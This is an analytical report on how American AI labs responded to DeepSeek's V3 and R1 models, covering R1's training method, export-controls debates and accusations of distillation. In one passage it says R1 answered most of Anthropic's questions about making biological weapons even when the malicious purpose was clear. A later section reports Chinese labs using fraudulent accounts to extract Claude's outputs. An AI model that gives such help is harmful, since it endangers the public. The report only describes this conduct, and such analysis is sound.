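# How American AI labs responded to DeepSeek: export controls, distillation accusations and claims of state control

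## DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models and the first weeks after their release

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company based in Hangzhou. Liang Wenfeng founded it in July 2023. High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang and two university classmates set up in 2016, owns and funds it. In December 2024 DeepSeek released the large language model V3. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which was built on the same base model and works through a problem step by step before answering. Both came close to the best American models of the day, and DeepSeek reported a training cost far below what its American rivals were thought to spend.

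Over the next eight weeks, American AI companies responded with three claims. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, argued that DeepSeek's results strengthened the case for keeping advanced chips out of China. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, suggested that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of American models. In March, OpenAI also called DeepSeek state-controlled and asked the US government to bar Chinese models from some uses. Judging these claims requires knowing something about how DeepSeek trained its models and which chips a Chinese company could lawfully buy.

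### The two models

V3 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and uses 37 billion of them to process each token (a word or part of a word). The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a main training run of under two months, on 14.8 trillion tokens of text and 2,048 H800 chips from the American company Nvidia. DeepSeek put the cost at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat the other openly downloadable models and did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 came close to the leading US models on some important tasks, but that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much better at real-world coding.

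R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a chain of thought before its answer. OpenAI had previewed the best-known model of this kind, o1, in September 2024, and very few others existed when R1 appeared. DeepSeek (2025) said in its announcement that R1 performed on a par with o1 in mathematics, coding and reasoning. R1 showed users its chain of thought, while OpenAI kept o1's hidden. Amodei suspected that this was a main reason for the attention R1 got, and thought V3 was the more impressive engineering.

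### How a base model becomes a reasoning model

DeepSeek first trained a base model for V3 on web pages and e-books. In this stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters each time to make the correct token a little more probable. This took about 96% of the chip time that DeepSeek reported for V3. A base model is good at continuing text but unreliable at answering questions, and may respond to a question with more questions.

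Developers usually fix this in two further steps. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect questions with good answers and train the model to imitate those answers. In reinforcement learning, they have the model produce its own answers, score them, and train it to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how DeepSeek did the second of these. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. A program checked the final result against the known solution, or ran the model's code against test cases, and gave each answer a reward $r_i$. The procedure then compared each answer with the rest of its group of $G$ answers (here 16):

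$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, and the other 12 get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the right answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable, with a limit on how much one step can change the model. The actual reward gave credit for correct final answers and for putting the reasoning between set markers, but not for the quality of the reasoning itself.

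DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model, without supervised fine-tuning, and called the result R1-Zero. During training, its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew much longer. They were also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, the team therefore began with supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It followed this with a round of reinforcement learning, more fine-tuning on a wider mix that included ordinary writing, and a last round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. R1's mathematics score was only slightly higher than R1-Zero's, at 79.8%, but R1 was more useful in general. It scored 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how often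 a judge prefers a model's answers to another's, compared with 24.7 for R1-Zero.

### Distillation, open weights and hosted services

Supervised fine-tuning needs example answers, and using another model, usually a stronger one, to write them is called distillation. For example, a developer might ask a strong model, "A train covers 180 kilometres in two and a half hours. How fast is it going?" The model replies that speed is distance divided by time, that 180 divided by 2.5 is 72, and that the train is going 72 kilometres per hour. The developer saves the question and the reply, does the same for many thousands of other questions, and fine-tunes a weaker model on the collection. The weaker model learns to imitate the worked steps as well as the results. The developer can collect the replies through an ordinary account, without access to the strong model's parameters.

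DeepSeek distils its own models openly. Together with R1 it released six smaller models trained on R1's outputs, and it rated the two largest as equal to OpenAI's o1-mini. V3 is also partly a product of distillation, because after building the base model DeepSeek used an early model of the R1 series to teach V3 to reason. R1's terms allow anyone to train on its outputs. *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI's terms do not allow rivals to do this with its models, and that the technique is common in the field. The dispute with DeepSeek is therefore about whose outputs it used and whether it had permission.

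The distinction between R1's open weights and DeepSeek's hosted service matters mostly for the argument about state control. DeepSeek published the model's trained parameters, or weights, under the MIT License, a permissive software licence. Anyone with enough computing power can download them, run the model on their own machines and change it. The company calls this "fully open-source", a slight overstatement because, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, it has not published the training data. DeepSeek also hosts R1 itself and offers it through a free app, a website and an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model.

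DeepSeek's hosted service collects users' prompts, uploaded files, chat history and device identifiers and stores them on servers in the People's Republic of China, according to the privacy policy quoted in Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025). People who run the downloaded weights on their own computers send DeepSeek nothing. American companies can also host the same weights on their own servers for customers, as Microsoft was doing within ten days of R1's release.

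### The chip rules up to January 2025

The US government first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The restrictions covered Nvidia's H100, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers the H800, a version designed to comply with the new rule. *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary from the policy research institute RAND, says the H800 matched the H100's performance. According to RAND, the Commerce Department recognised the mistake about a month after issuing the rule but did not bar the H800 until October 2023. Chinese companies could therefore lawfully buy the H800 for roughly a year, and DeepSeek later said it had used that chip to train V3.

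A third Hopper chip, the H20, was still legal to export in January 2025. According to RAND, the H100 has 6.7 times the H20's computing performance, which makes the H20 a poor chip for training. But the H20 moves data quickly between memory and processor, and this high memory bandwidth matters more for running a finished model than for training one. Reasoning models make this more important, because they produce long chains of thought and so need more computing to answer each question.

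Washington added several further rules just before R1 came out, none of which could have had much effect on V3 or R1. In December 2024 it restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, which lets AI chips run models quickly. News of the plan had been out since July, and RAND thinks the delay let Chinese firms stockpile. In January 2025 Washington required chip manufacturers to carry out more checks, after reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC had made hundreds of thousands of restricted chip dies for the Chinese firm Huawei. That month it also issued the "AI diffusion framework", aimed at smuggling and at Chinese-run data centres in other countries.

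### From 20 January to 13 March 2025

V3 had received little public attention in December, although its technical report contained the cost figure that later upset investors. R1 came with a free app, which reached first place among free downloads in Apple's App Store over the weekend of 25 and 26 January, ahead of ChatGPT.

On Monday 27 January technology shares fell sharply. Nvidia lost 17% of its value, or roughly $600 billion, which NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* called the largest one-day loss for any US company. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, reports that Oracle fell about 15%, and that two power companies also fell, Constellation Energy by 20% and Vistra by more than a quarter. Investors in the power companies had been counting on new data centres to need electricity. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen spoke of "AI's Sputnik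 moment". President Trump called the news a positive development and a wake-up call for American industry.

The heads of the American labs sounded calmer than the market. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that evening that R1 was impressive for its price and that it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor", as quoted in The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'*. He promised much better models and said computing power mattered more than ever. However, Axios counted Meta among the companies DeepSeek had alarmed. Meta had a particular reason to worry because its Llama models were also open-weight, and V3 had beaten its open rivals in DeepSeek's tests.

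Most of the positions in the later argument appeared on one day, Wednesday 29 January. Willison (2025), a software developer and widely read blogger, linked that day to Amodei's new essay, which argued that DeepSeek's success made chip controls more important. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argued nearly the opposite in *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025). OpenAI told reporters that companies in China and elsewhere were constantly trying to distil American models, and Nolan reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, claimed there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had done so.

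That Wednesday, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, was investigating with OpenAI whether DeepSeek had taken OpenAI's outputs, according to press reports. It also added R1 to its catalogue of models for customers, as chief executive Satya Nadella told investors on the company's earnings call (Microsoft, 2025). Nadella expected cheaper AI to bring "exponentially more demand". CRN's *Microsoft Q2 2025 Earnings* reports that, when asked directly about DeepSeek, he credited it with "some real innovations" and called the model good news for Microsoft. That is plausible because Microsoft rents out computing power and sells the software on which people run models, but the same may not be true for a lab that depends on income from its own models.

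Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI unit DeepMind, also saw no cause for alarm, but for a different reason. On 9 February he called DeepSeek's model probably the best work to have come out of China but said it showed "no actual new scientific advance" (NBC Miami, *DeepSeek's AI model is 'the best work' out of China*). *Google AI chief says DeepSeek's cost claims are 'exaggerated'* (Sun and Mackenzie, 2025) describes an interview the next day in which he said that DeepSeek was not unusually efficient and that Google's Gemini did better for its cost. He gave no figures. He also said that DeepSeek seemed to have distilled from some Western models, but gave no specifics. By then US authorities had opened an inquiry into whether DeepSeek had evaded the chip rules by buying through Singapore.

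Altman welcomed DeepSeek as a new competitor in January, but on 13 March OpenAI sent the US government a policy submission that described the company as state-controlled and proposed barring Chinese models from some uses.

Three disputes remained after these weeks. The first is about what DeepSeek's results show about chip export controls, given that it trained V3 on chips that Washington had at first allowed and then barred. The second is about distillation. OpenAI made a factual accusation but declined to give details when Nolan asked for the evidence. The third is about how far the Chinese government directs a company owned by a hedge fund, and what a ban would achieve against a model that anyone can already download.

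## Anthropic's case that DeepSeek's results call for stricter chip controls

Amodei was calling for stricter chip controls two weeks before R1 came out. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, published in The Wall Street Journal on 6 January 2025, Amodei and Pottinger (2025) urged the incoming administration to keep the controls and close the gaps in them. Matt Pottinger had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. They predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering. They also warned that China was using shell companies to set up data centres in countries that could still import the best American chips. As evidence that the controls worked, they cited the head of a leading Chinese AI company, who had called the chip embargo his main obstacle.

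After DeepSeek released R1, some commentators concluded that the chip export controls were not holding Chinese companies back. Amodei replied on 29 January, in "On DeepSeek and Export Controls", that DeepSeek's releases made the controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". In a footnote, he accepted DeepSeek's own account of its training and took no position on reports that it had distilled Western models.

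*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) says that Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls because they limit the computing power available to Claude's Chinese competitors. It adds that by September 2026 the company was ahead in the AI race and preparing to list its shares.

### Why cheaper training does not mean fewer chips

Amodei thought that AI companies would not need fewer chips if models became cheaper to train, and he called the fall in Nvidia's share price "baffling". He gave three reasons, all about how companies spend money on training.

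He started with scaling laws, the finding that models get steadily better as developers spend more on training them. In his made-up example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%.

Developers also keep finding ways to get the same result for less. If a new method doubles efficiency, the 40% model costs $5 million instead of $10 million. Amodei wrote that every leading lab regularly finds improvements of about 1.2 times, sometimes of about 2 times, and occasionally of about 10 times. In 2020 his team estimated that better algorithms alone gave a gain of about 1.68 times a year. In 2025 he guessed that the yearly gain was about 4 times. Companies spend the savings on better models. A company with $10 million and a twofold gain will train a model that would previously have cost $20 million,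 because the better model is worth more to it than the $5 million it could have saved.

The third reason concerned reasoning models. Reinforcement learning for chains of thought was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. Any company with a strong base model, such as DeepSeek's V3, could therefore make a good reasoning model cheaply. Amodei expected this to be temporary, because companies were already working to raise their spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars, and at that scale chips would matter again. On this view, R1's closeness to o1 is little evidence of who would be ahead two years later.

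### Whether V3 was unusually cheap

Amodei used his fourfold guess to judge V3's stated cost of about $5.6 million. He compared it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had cost "a few $10M's" and which Anthropic had trained 9 to 12 months before he wrote. With costs falling fourfold a year, an equally good model should have been three to four times cheaper by then. He also thought that V3 was the weaker model, and allowed a factor of two for this. In other words, a model of V3's quality would have cost half as much as Sonnet even with no gain in efficiency. Using the upper figure for the efficiency gain gives

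$$4 \times 2 = 8$$

So a company innovating at the usual pace could have expected to train a model like V3 for about an eighth of Sonnet's cost.

Amodei declined to say exactly what Sonnet had cost, so the figures here are illustrative. If Sonnet cost $45 million, an eighth of that is $5.6 million, and V3 was exactly on the trend. If Sonnet cost $30 million, the expected cost was $3.75 million, and V3 was more expensive than the trend. V3 beats the trend only if Sonnet cost more than $45 million, which is why Amodei called DeepSeek "on-trend at best".

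The result depends heavily on both factors. With the older figure of 1.68 instead of 4, the expected saving is only about 3.4-fold. A $30 million Sonnet would then imply about $9 million for a model like V3, and DeepSeek would have done clearly better than the trend. The allowance for quality is also open to dispute, because DeepSeek's own tests put V3 about level with Sonnet, while Amodei relied partly on Anthropic's internal tests. To show how fast costs were falling, he noted that Sonnet, released 15 months after the original GPT-4, outscored it on almost all benchmarks at about a tenth of the API price. A fourfold yearly fall would reduce costs about 5.7-fold over that period, so his guess does not look too high, although API prices are not training costs.

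The arithmetic refutes the popular claim that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions, but it is too rough to show whether DeepSeek was somewhat ahead of or behind the trend.

Amodei added that DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion and far more than it used to train V3. If that unconfirmed estimate is right, DeepSeek's resources were not much smaller than those of its American rivals. He did think it was new, and "geopolitically significant", that a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected fall in costs.

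### From chip supply to a unipolar or bipolar world

If Chinese engineers are as good as American ones, and efficiency gains soon reach everyone, then the supply of chips is the main advantage the United States has left, and DeepSeek's results become an argument for stricter controls. In an interview a week after the essay, Amodei told Schneider (2025), who hosts the China-focused podcast ChinaTalk, that DeepSeek had joined the three to five American companies able to make models at or near the frontier. He said that whether it stayed there would depend on how many chips it could get.

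Amodei predicted that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He wrote that several American companies would definitely have the chips, but that China would need to import them because its own would not compete with American ones any time soon.

Amodei thought the export controls had never been meant to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. He argued that a billion dollars of trade can be hidden, but that $10 billion is hard to hide and $100 billion harder still. At the price he gave for DeepSeek's chips, a million would cost about $20 billion, and they might also be physically difficult to smuggle. He concluded that only well-enforced controls could keep China from getting millions of chips.

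If China gets them anyway, both it and the United States have very powerful AI, which Amodei called a bipolar world. He thought China could then put more talent, money and attention into military uses, and with its large industrial base might pull far ahead of the rest of the world, "not just for AI but for everything". If China does not get them, only the United States and its allies have such models, and the world is unipolar for at least a while. Because AI can help build better AI, he thought a temporary lead might become lasting.

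Amodei wrote that he did not see DeepSeek's staff as adversaries and that they seemed to be "smart, curious researchers who just want to make useful technology". He objected that they are "beholden to an authoritarian government" that has violated human rights and would be less restrained if it matched the United States in AI. He also said he wanted China to have the medical and scientific benefits of AI, but not military dominance. In the interview with Schneider, he suggested that an American company could separate the two by letting people in China use a powerful model through an API for drug development while blocking requests about hydrogen bombs.

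*Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'*, an article on the technology news site 404 Media, objected that American companies also build military AI, citing OpenAI's partnership with the weapons maker Anduril. It also asked why the only choice should be between American and Chinese domination. These objections show that Amodei's preference for the unipolar world depends on trusting the American government with the power that the chips would give China, but they do not refute the forecast of what would happen if China had them.

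### Which steps follow and which are forecasts

Amodei's best-supported conclusion is that efficiency gains are no reason to lift the controls, because they make every chip that reaches China more valuable to it. This holds whether or not DeepSeek was ahead of the cost trend, as long as companies still find larger training runs worthwhile.

However, the same efficiency gains limit how long the controls can keep China from reaching any given level of AI. Suppose that in 2027 such a model needs a million chips and a Chinese lab has only 50,000. If the requirement falls fourfold a year, it reaches 50,000 after a little over two years. The real delay would be somewhat longer, since part of the yearly gain comes from newer hardware that the controls would withhold. Amodei held a similar view, telling Schneider that a lead of more than two years was not feasible and that the United States should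 aim for two.

Two years may not be enough for a lasting advantage. That depends on AI speeding up its own development so much that the country behind cannot catch up, which Amodei called only a possibility. In the interview he gave a different reason for wanting the lead. If the two countries are level, neither can slow down without falling behind, whereas a country that is two years ahead could use six months of that time to make its systems safe. This argument holds even if the lead is temporary, but only if the leading companies use the time for safety. Amodei returned to the idea in the autumn of 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed slowing AI development and seeking coordination with authoritarian governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called for combining this with "holding the line on export controls".

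The argument also depends on timing. Amodei accepted that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up over 10 to 15 years, but considered this almost irrelevant because the critical period would be 2026 and 2027, "or at the latest, 2030". If very powerful AI takes much longer than that, the controls may only delay China until it can make its own chips. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described such AI as likely if the scaling laws held for another year or two, which puts it at the end of his original range or slightly later.

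The claim about smuggling is broadly plausible. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) reports that American prosecutors have since charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. That is more than the $1 billion that Amodei thought could be hidden, but much less than $20 billion, and the authorities found out.

A larger weakness is that Chinese companies did not have to smuggle American chips. Nvidia could still lawfully sell the H20 in China, and Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites press figures of a million H20s shipped there in 2024, for $12 billion. The H20 is much weaker than the H100 for training, and by RAND's ratio, those million chips had the raw computing performance of about 150,000 H100s. Amodei saw this gap and called for a ban on the H20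 in his essay.

Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad. Amodei told Schneider that he was less immediately worried about this because the American side can cut off access at any time, though he said the practice would need to be stopped at scale. By May 2026 Anthropic was treating it as a serious gap in the controls. The company cited a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. This was possible because US export law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use.

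Theft is another way around the controls, so a unipolar world requires secure labs as well as export controls. In the thread *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* on the online forum LessWrong, a commenter argued that China and several other countries would be able to steal the first such models almost immediately. The thread also includes the charitable reply that the thieves would probably lack the chips to run the models on a competitive scale. Amodei said that running a stolen model is not very difficult but that using it to develop the next one is much harder. He also described Anthropic's security at the time as strong but "relatively ordinary" for a technology company, with protection against state thieves still to come.

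Finally, Amodei took DeepSeek's reported mix of chips as a sign that the controls were "actually working and adapting", since otherwise the company would have had only H100s. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because many of the chips were H800s, which RAND considered as good as the H100. Amodei himself told Schneider that Anthropic had noticed early on that developers could work around the H800's slower links between chips when training. V3 therefore shows what good engineers could do with chips they bought before Washington tightened the rules in October 2023. It does not show that the controls failed or that the tightened rules work.

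### What Anthropic asked the government to do

The proposals in Anthropic's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), a submission of 6 March to the White House science office, were quite specific. Anthropic wanted the government to

- restrict the H20, because it is good at generating text and reinforcement learning requires a great deal of generated text;
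- require countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign agreements with Washington before they could host data centres with more than 50,000 American chips;
- lower the limit under which buyers in most countries could order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without review;
- give more money to the Commerce Department bureau that enforces the controls.

Anthropic also asked for help protecting its models, and warned that the theft of a single leading model could badly damage the system of controls. It argued for government testing as well, because R1 had answered most of Anthropic's questions about making biological weapons, even when the malicious purpose was clear. Anthropic did not think R1 was capable enough to be dangerous in this way, but worried that later models would be.

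In April the Trump administration restricted the H20. On 29 April Anthropic asked the Commerce Department to keep the AI diffusion framework, the January rule aimed at smuggling and at data centres abroad. It warned that by 2027 training could cost ten times as much in countries stuck with older chips as in those with current ones. A section of its comment headed "DeepSeek shows the value in denying China access to powerful chips" quotes Liang, DeepSeek's founder, saying that the embargo was the company's main constraint and that Chinese labs might need up to four times the computing power of American ones for the same results.

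Liang's statement is useful evidence because he had no obvious reason to help the case for controls. But he attributed part of the fourfold gap to "data efficiency", which depends on method rather than chip supply. The next day, Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) attributed the whole gap to chip restrictions, under the label "DeepSeek Shows Controls Work". This is also in some tension with Amodei's essay, in which he had written that DeepSeek was not substantially more constrained than American companies. Both claims can be true if chips did not hold back V3 but did limit what DeepSeek could train next.

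The comment also cites figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Since late 2021, American labs had increased the computing used to train their models about fivefold a year, and Chinese labs only threefold. At those rates, the gap grows by two thirds each year and more than quadruples in three years. Anthropic concluded that the controls had "seemingly slowed" Chinese labs. However, the slowdown in these figures starts in late 2021, before the first controls in October 2022, so the controls cannot have caused all of it.

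In the weeks before the January 2026 Davos meeting, Trump loosened the rules and let Nvidia sell China the H200, a more powerful chip, in return for a 25% cut for the US government. Amodei called this a "major mistake", SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over ‘crazy’ decision* (2026). In his September essay on slowing AI down, he asked Washington to block sales to China of powerful chips and the equipment to make them, and to crack down on Chinese use of data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry attacked the essay the same month, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

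### Distillation as an argument for chip controls

In February 2026 Anthropic addressed distillation, which Amodei's essay had left out. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to train on Claude's outputs, and then drew two conclusions about chips.

Anthropic argued that people had misread China's progress as proof that clever engineering could get around the chip controls. It said this progress depended "in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". If so, Chinese labs are less independent of American technology than their results suggest, and would fall further behind if they lost access to American models. But Anthropic did not say how large that part was, or how much of it applied to DeepSeek's V3 and R1. Amodei's original argument did not depend on this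 claim, since he had taken DeepSeek's account of its training at face value.

Anthropic also concluded that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so restricting chips also restricts distillation. This is partly true, because a lab needs a strong base model before it can make much use of another model's answers, and building one took up nearly all of V3's reported chip time. Imitating the answers takes far less computing. Amodei had written that making R1 from V3 was "probably very cheap". Chip controls therefore limit a lab's base model much more than they limit the copying. Anthropic wrote in May that Chinese labs still need a minimum amount of computing to distil effectively, but gave no figure.

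Anthropic acknowledged that distillation also weakens chip controls, because a lab that can learn from Claude's answers needs fewer chips to reach a given level of capability. That changes the argument Amodei made in January 2025, when he called chip controls the most important factor in whether the world became unipolar or bipolar. In the May 2026 paper, Anthropic asked for action on both chips and access to models, and thought the two together might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. It put the current lead at several months or more.

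The newer version of the argument is harder to test. In the May paper, Anthropic called the controls "incredibly successful" and attributed how close Chinese models are to American ones to talent, gaps in the rules and distillation. This reasoning supports the controls whether Chinese models fall behind, which counts as success, or keep up, which counts as a reason to tighten the rules. Anthropic may well be right on both counts, but the quality of Chinese models can't settle the matter without separate evidence of which chips the Chinese labs used and how much they learned from American models.

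## The case that DeepSeek showed the chip controls failing

Critics of the controls drew the opposite conclusion from the same models as Amodei. Brookings said the controls "may actually be accelerating" China's progress in AI. Some of the critics' arguments are about DeepSeek itself, which built a strong model with chips it could lawfully buy and may have become more inventive because it had few of them. Others are about the chip industry, where the controls cost American companies sales and may help their Chinese competitors. These arguments need separate answers because some could be right and others wrong.

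### A strong model on permitted chips

The United States restricted chip exports to hold back Chinese AI, but a Chinese company still came close to the American frontier. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek's V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse. Meta used about 31 million H100 hours to train its model, while DeepSeek used under 3 million H800 hours. If good engineering can make up for a difference that large, even well-enforced limits on hardware may not keep a Chinese lab far behind the frontier.

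The usual reply is that Washington set the limits badly. Gregory Allen, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains the mistake in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (March 2025). The October 2022 rule set thresholds for a chip's processing power and for the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Officials expected Chinese customers to fall back on a chip from 2017, because designing a new one to fit the rule normally takes years. But Nvidia builds its chips with small electrical fuses that it can blow to switch off faulty parts. It blew some of them on its A100 chip to slow data exchange with other chips, without reducing its processing power, and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. The H800 needed only minor redesign. Over the next year Nvidia sold more than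 $9 billion of products to China, though not all of them were AI chips.

V3 is therefore poor evidence about a rule that works as intended. RAND thinks that if Washington had closed the gap sooner, DeepSeek would have had to train on the much weaker H20 and would have found it harder. But it might still have succeeded. By RAND's ratio, matching the raw computing performance of the 2,048 chips that trained V3 would take about 13,700 H20s, and one estimate cited by CSIS puts DeepSeek's stock at 30,000. The controls failed if they were meant to stop any Chinese company from building a model like V3, and a better rule might have failed too. But V3 does not test whether controls can achieve the aim Amodei described, which was to keep China from getting millions of chips.

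RAND and CSIS also argue that the controls act slowly. DeepSeek's parent company, High-Flyer, had bought 10,000 A100s before the first rule, and DeepSeek could keep using them. Allen expects the controls to have their main effect over the next few rounds of growth, when leading models need ten or a hundred times as much computing. That is reasonable, but it means the effect has to arrive before Chinese chipmakers catch up. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), export controls have historically had little long-run success in stopping a technology from spreading.

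### Whether scarcity caused the innovation

In its commentary, Brookings mainly argues that a lab that can always get more chips has little incentive to use them well. DeepSeek did not have that option, so its engineers worked on training models efficiently. Brookings considers it inevitable that China will one day make its own leading chips. On this view, China would then have both the chips and the efficient methods, and the controls could leave it stronger than if Washington had never imposed them.

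There is decent evidence that the controls influenced what DeepSeek worked on. The H800's main weakness was the slow links between chips, and many of DeepSeek's methods are well suited to that limit. Allen accepts that DeepSeek chose its research partly for this reason. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found a similar pattern across China. After the 2022 controls, research there put relatively more emphasis on compressing models, running them efficiently and fine-tuning them with little computing power. They treat this as an association. ChatGPT came out a few weeks after the first controls, which makes it hard to isolate the controls' effect.

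It is harder to show that scarcity made DeepSeek more inventive than it would have been with plenty of chips. Every AI company tries to use computing efficiently. RAND notes that over 12 years the computing needed for a given result had halved about every eight months, a 262,000-fold reduction, and most of that came before any controls. High-Flyer also had its own reasons to care about efficiency, since trading firms compete to act nanoseconds sooner than their rivals. According to CSIS, it was working obsessively on fast computing before DeepSeek existed.

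Multi-head latent attention, one of DeepSeek's best-known methods, cuts a model's memory use to between 5% and 13% of what the common design needs. In a July 2024 interview with a Chinese outlet, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates, Liang said that a young researcher had been summarising how such designs had evolved and "just thought to design an alternative", which a team then spent months getting to work. This sounds more like curiosity than a response to American export rules. But Liang also said that DeepSeek studied new model structures to build stronger models "with limited resources", so scarcity may have decided which ideas the company backed.

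RAND argues that a shortage of chips also limits how many experiments a lab can run. If scarcity helped research, it says, startups with little computing power would lead the field. This is a little unfair to Brookings, which was writing about a lab that had thousands of chips and wanted more. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) also gives some reason to doubt that the shortage prevented many discoveries. Barnett looked up the computing power behind 36 methods used in the first stage of training V3 and Llama 3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than eight H100s, and Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow this kind of progress in rival countries.

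The figures leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing at scale, so the researchers used more computing than the figures show. The amount also roughly doubles each year. Even so, if many good ideas need few chips, the controls will not stop Chinese labs from having them, though researchers with plenty of chips can have them too.

American companies can also use DeepSeek's discoveries, because DeepSeek published nearly all of its methods. CSIS reported in March 2025 that American labs were already adapting them. A method that halves the computing needed for a task helps a company with 200,000 chips more than it helps one with 20,000. The controls could therefore speed up Chinese research and still leave China further behind, as long as Chinese labs stay short of chips.

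### Lost sales and Chinese chipmaking

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thinks Chinese companies will not stay short of chips for long. He told reporters in Taipei on 21 May 2025 that "the export control was a failure" and had given Chinese companies the energy and government support to develop faster (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*). He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% since the start of Joe Biden's presidency. By October he said it was zero (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*).

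Huang set out the full argument a week after the Taipei event, on NVIDIA's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). He said China has about half of the world's AI researchers, who will have computing power with or without American chips. Any software they write for Nvidia's chips makes those chips more useful to everyone. If the controls push them to Chinese chips, they will improve the software for those instead, and Chinese chipmakers will grow strong enough at home to compete abroad. Huang cited DeepSeek as an example, saying that America wins when such models run best on American hardware. He also called the assumption that China cannot make AI chips "clearly wrong".

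Nvidia has a commercial interest in this debate, as Anthropic does on the other side. Nvidia expected to lose about $8 billion in H20 sales in the following quarter, and valued the Chinese market it could no longer serve at nearly $50 billion.

CSIS replies that the United States loses less than the drop in Chinese sales suggests. Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so every chip it sold to China would have left one fewer for other customers, most of them American. Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, described a dinner at which he and Elon Musk begged Huang for more chips. Nvidia's revenue also rose 69% in the year to April 2025 despite the new limits, which is consistent with CSIS's argument. The argument does not apply to H20s that Nvidia had already made, which the company said had no market outside China, and it would no longer hold if the shortage ended.

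The effect on Chinese chipmaking is harder to judge. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies, which found that those affected by export controls spent more on research and filed more patents. That doesn't show that their chips improved. In February 2025 RAND thought Huawei was falling further behind. Its Ascend 910B AI chip was only 1.2 times as good as the previous version, while the leading companies were tripling performance with each generation. RAND attributed this to separate controls on chipmaking machines. Beijing had also made technological self-reliance a national priority in its five-year plans before October 2022, so Chinese chipmakers would have had government support without the controls. The controls did add customers, because Chinese AI companies that could not get the best Nvidia chips had a reason to try Huawei's.

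DeepSeek has since become one of those customers. *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* (Zhang, July 2026) describes minutes of a meeting between Liang and investors. According to the minutes, DeepSeek was adapting its models to Huawei's chips and using its own programming language to depend less on Nvidia's software. The minutes describe Huawei's newest system as comparable to Nvidia's GB200, with making enough of the systems as the main problem. DeepSeek's move toward Huawei is close to what Huang had warned about, but the supply problem also means that Chinese labs were still short of chips more than three years after the first controls.

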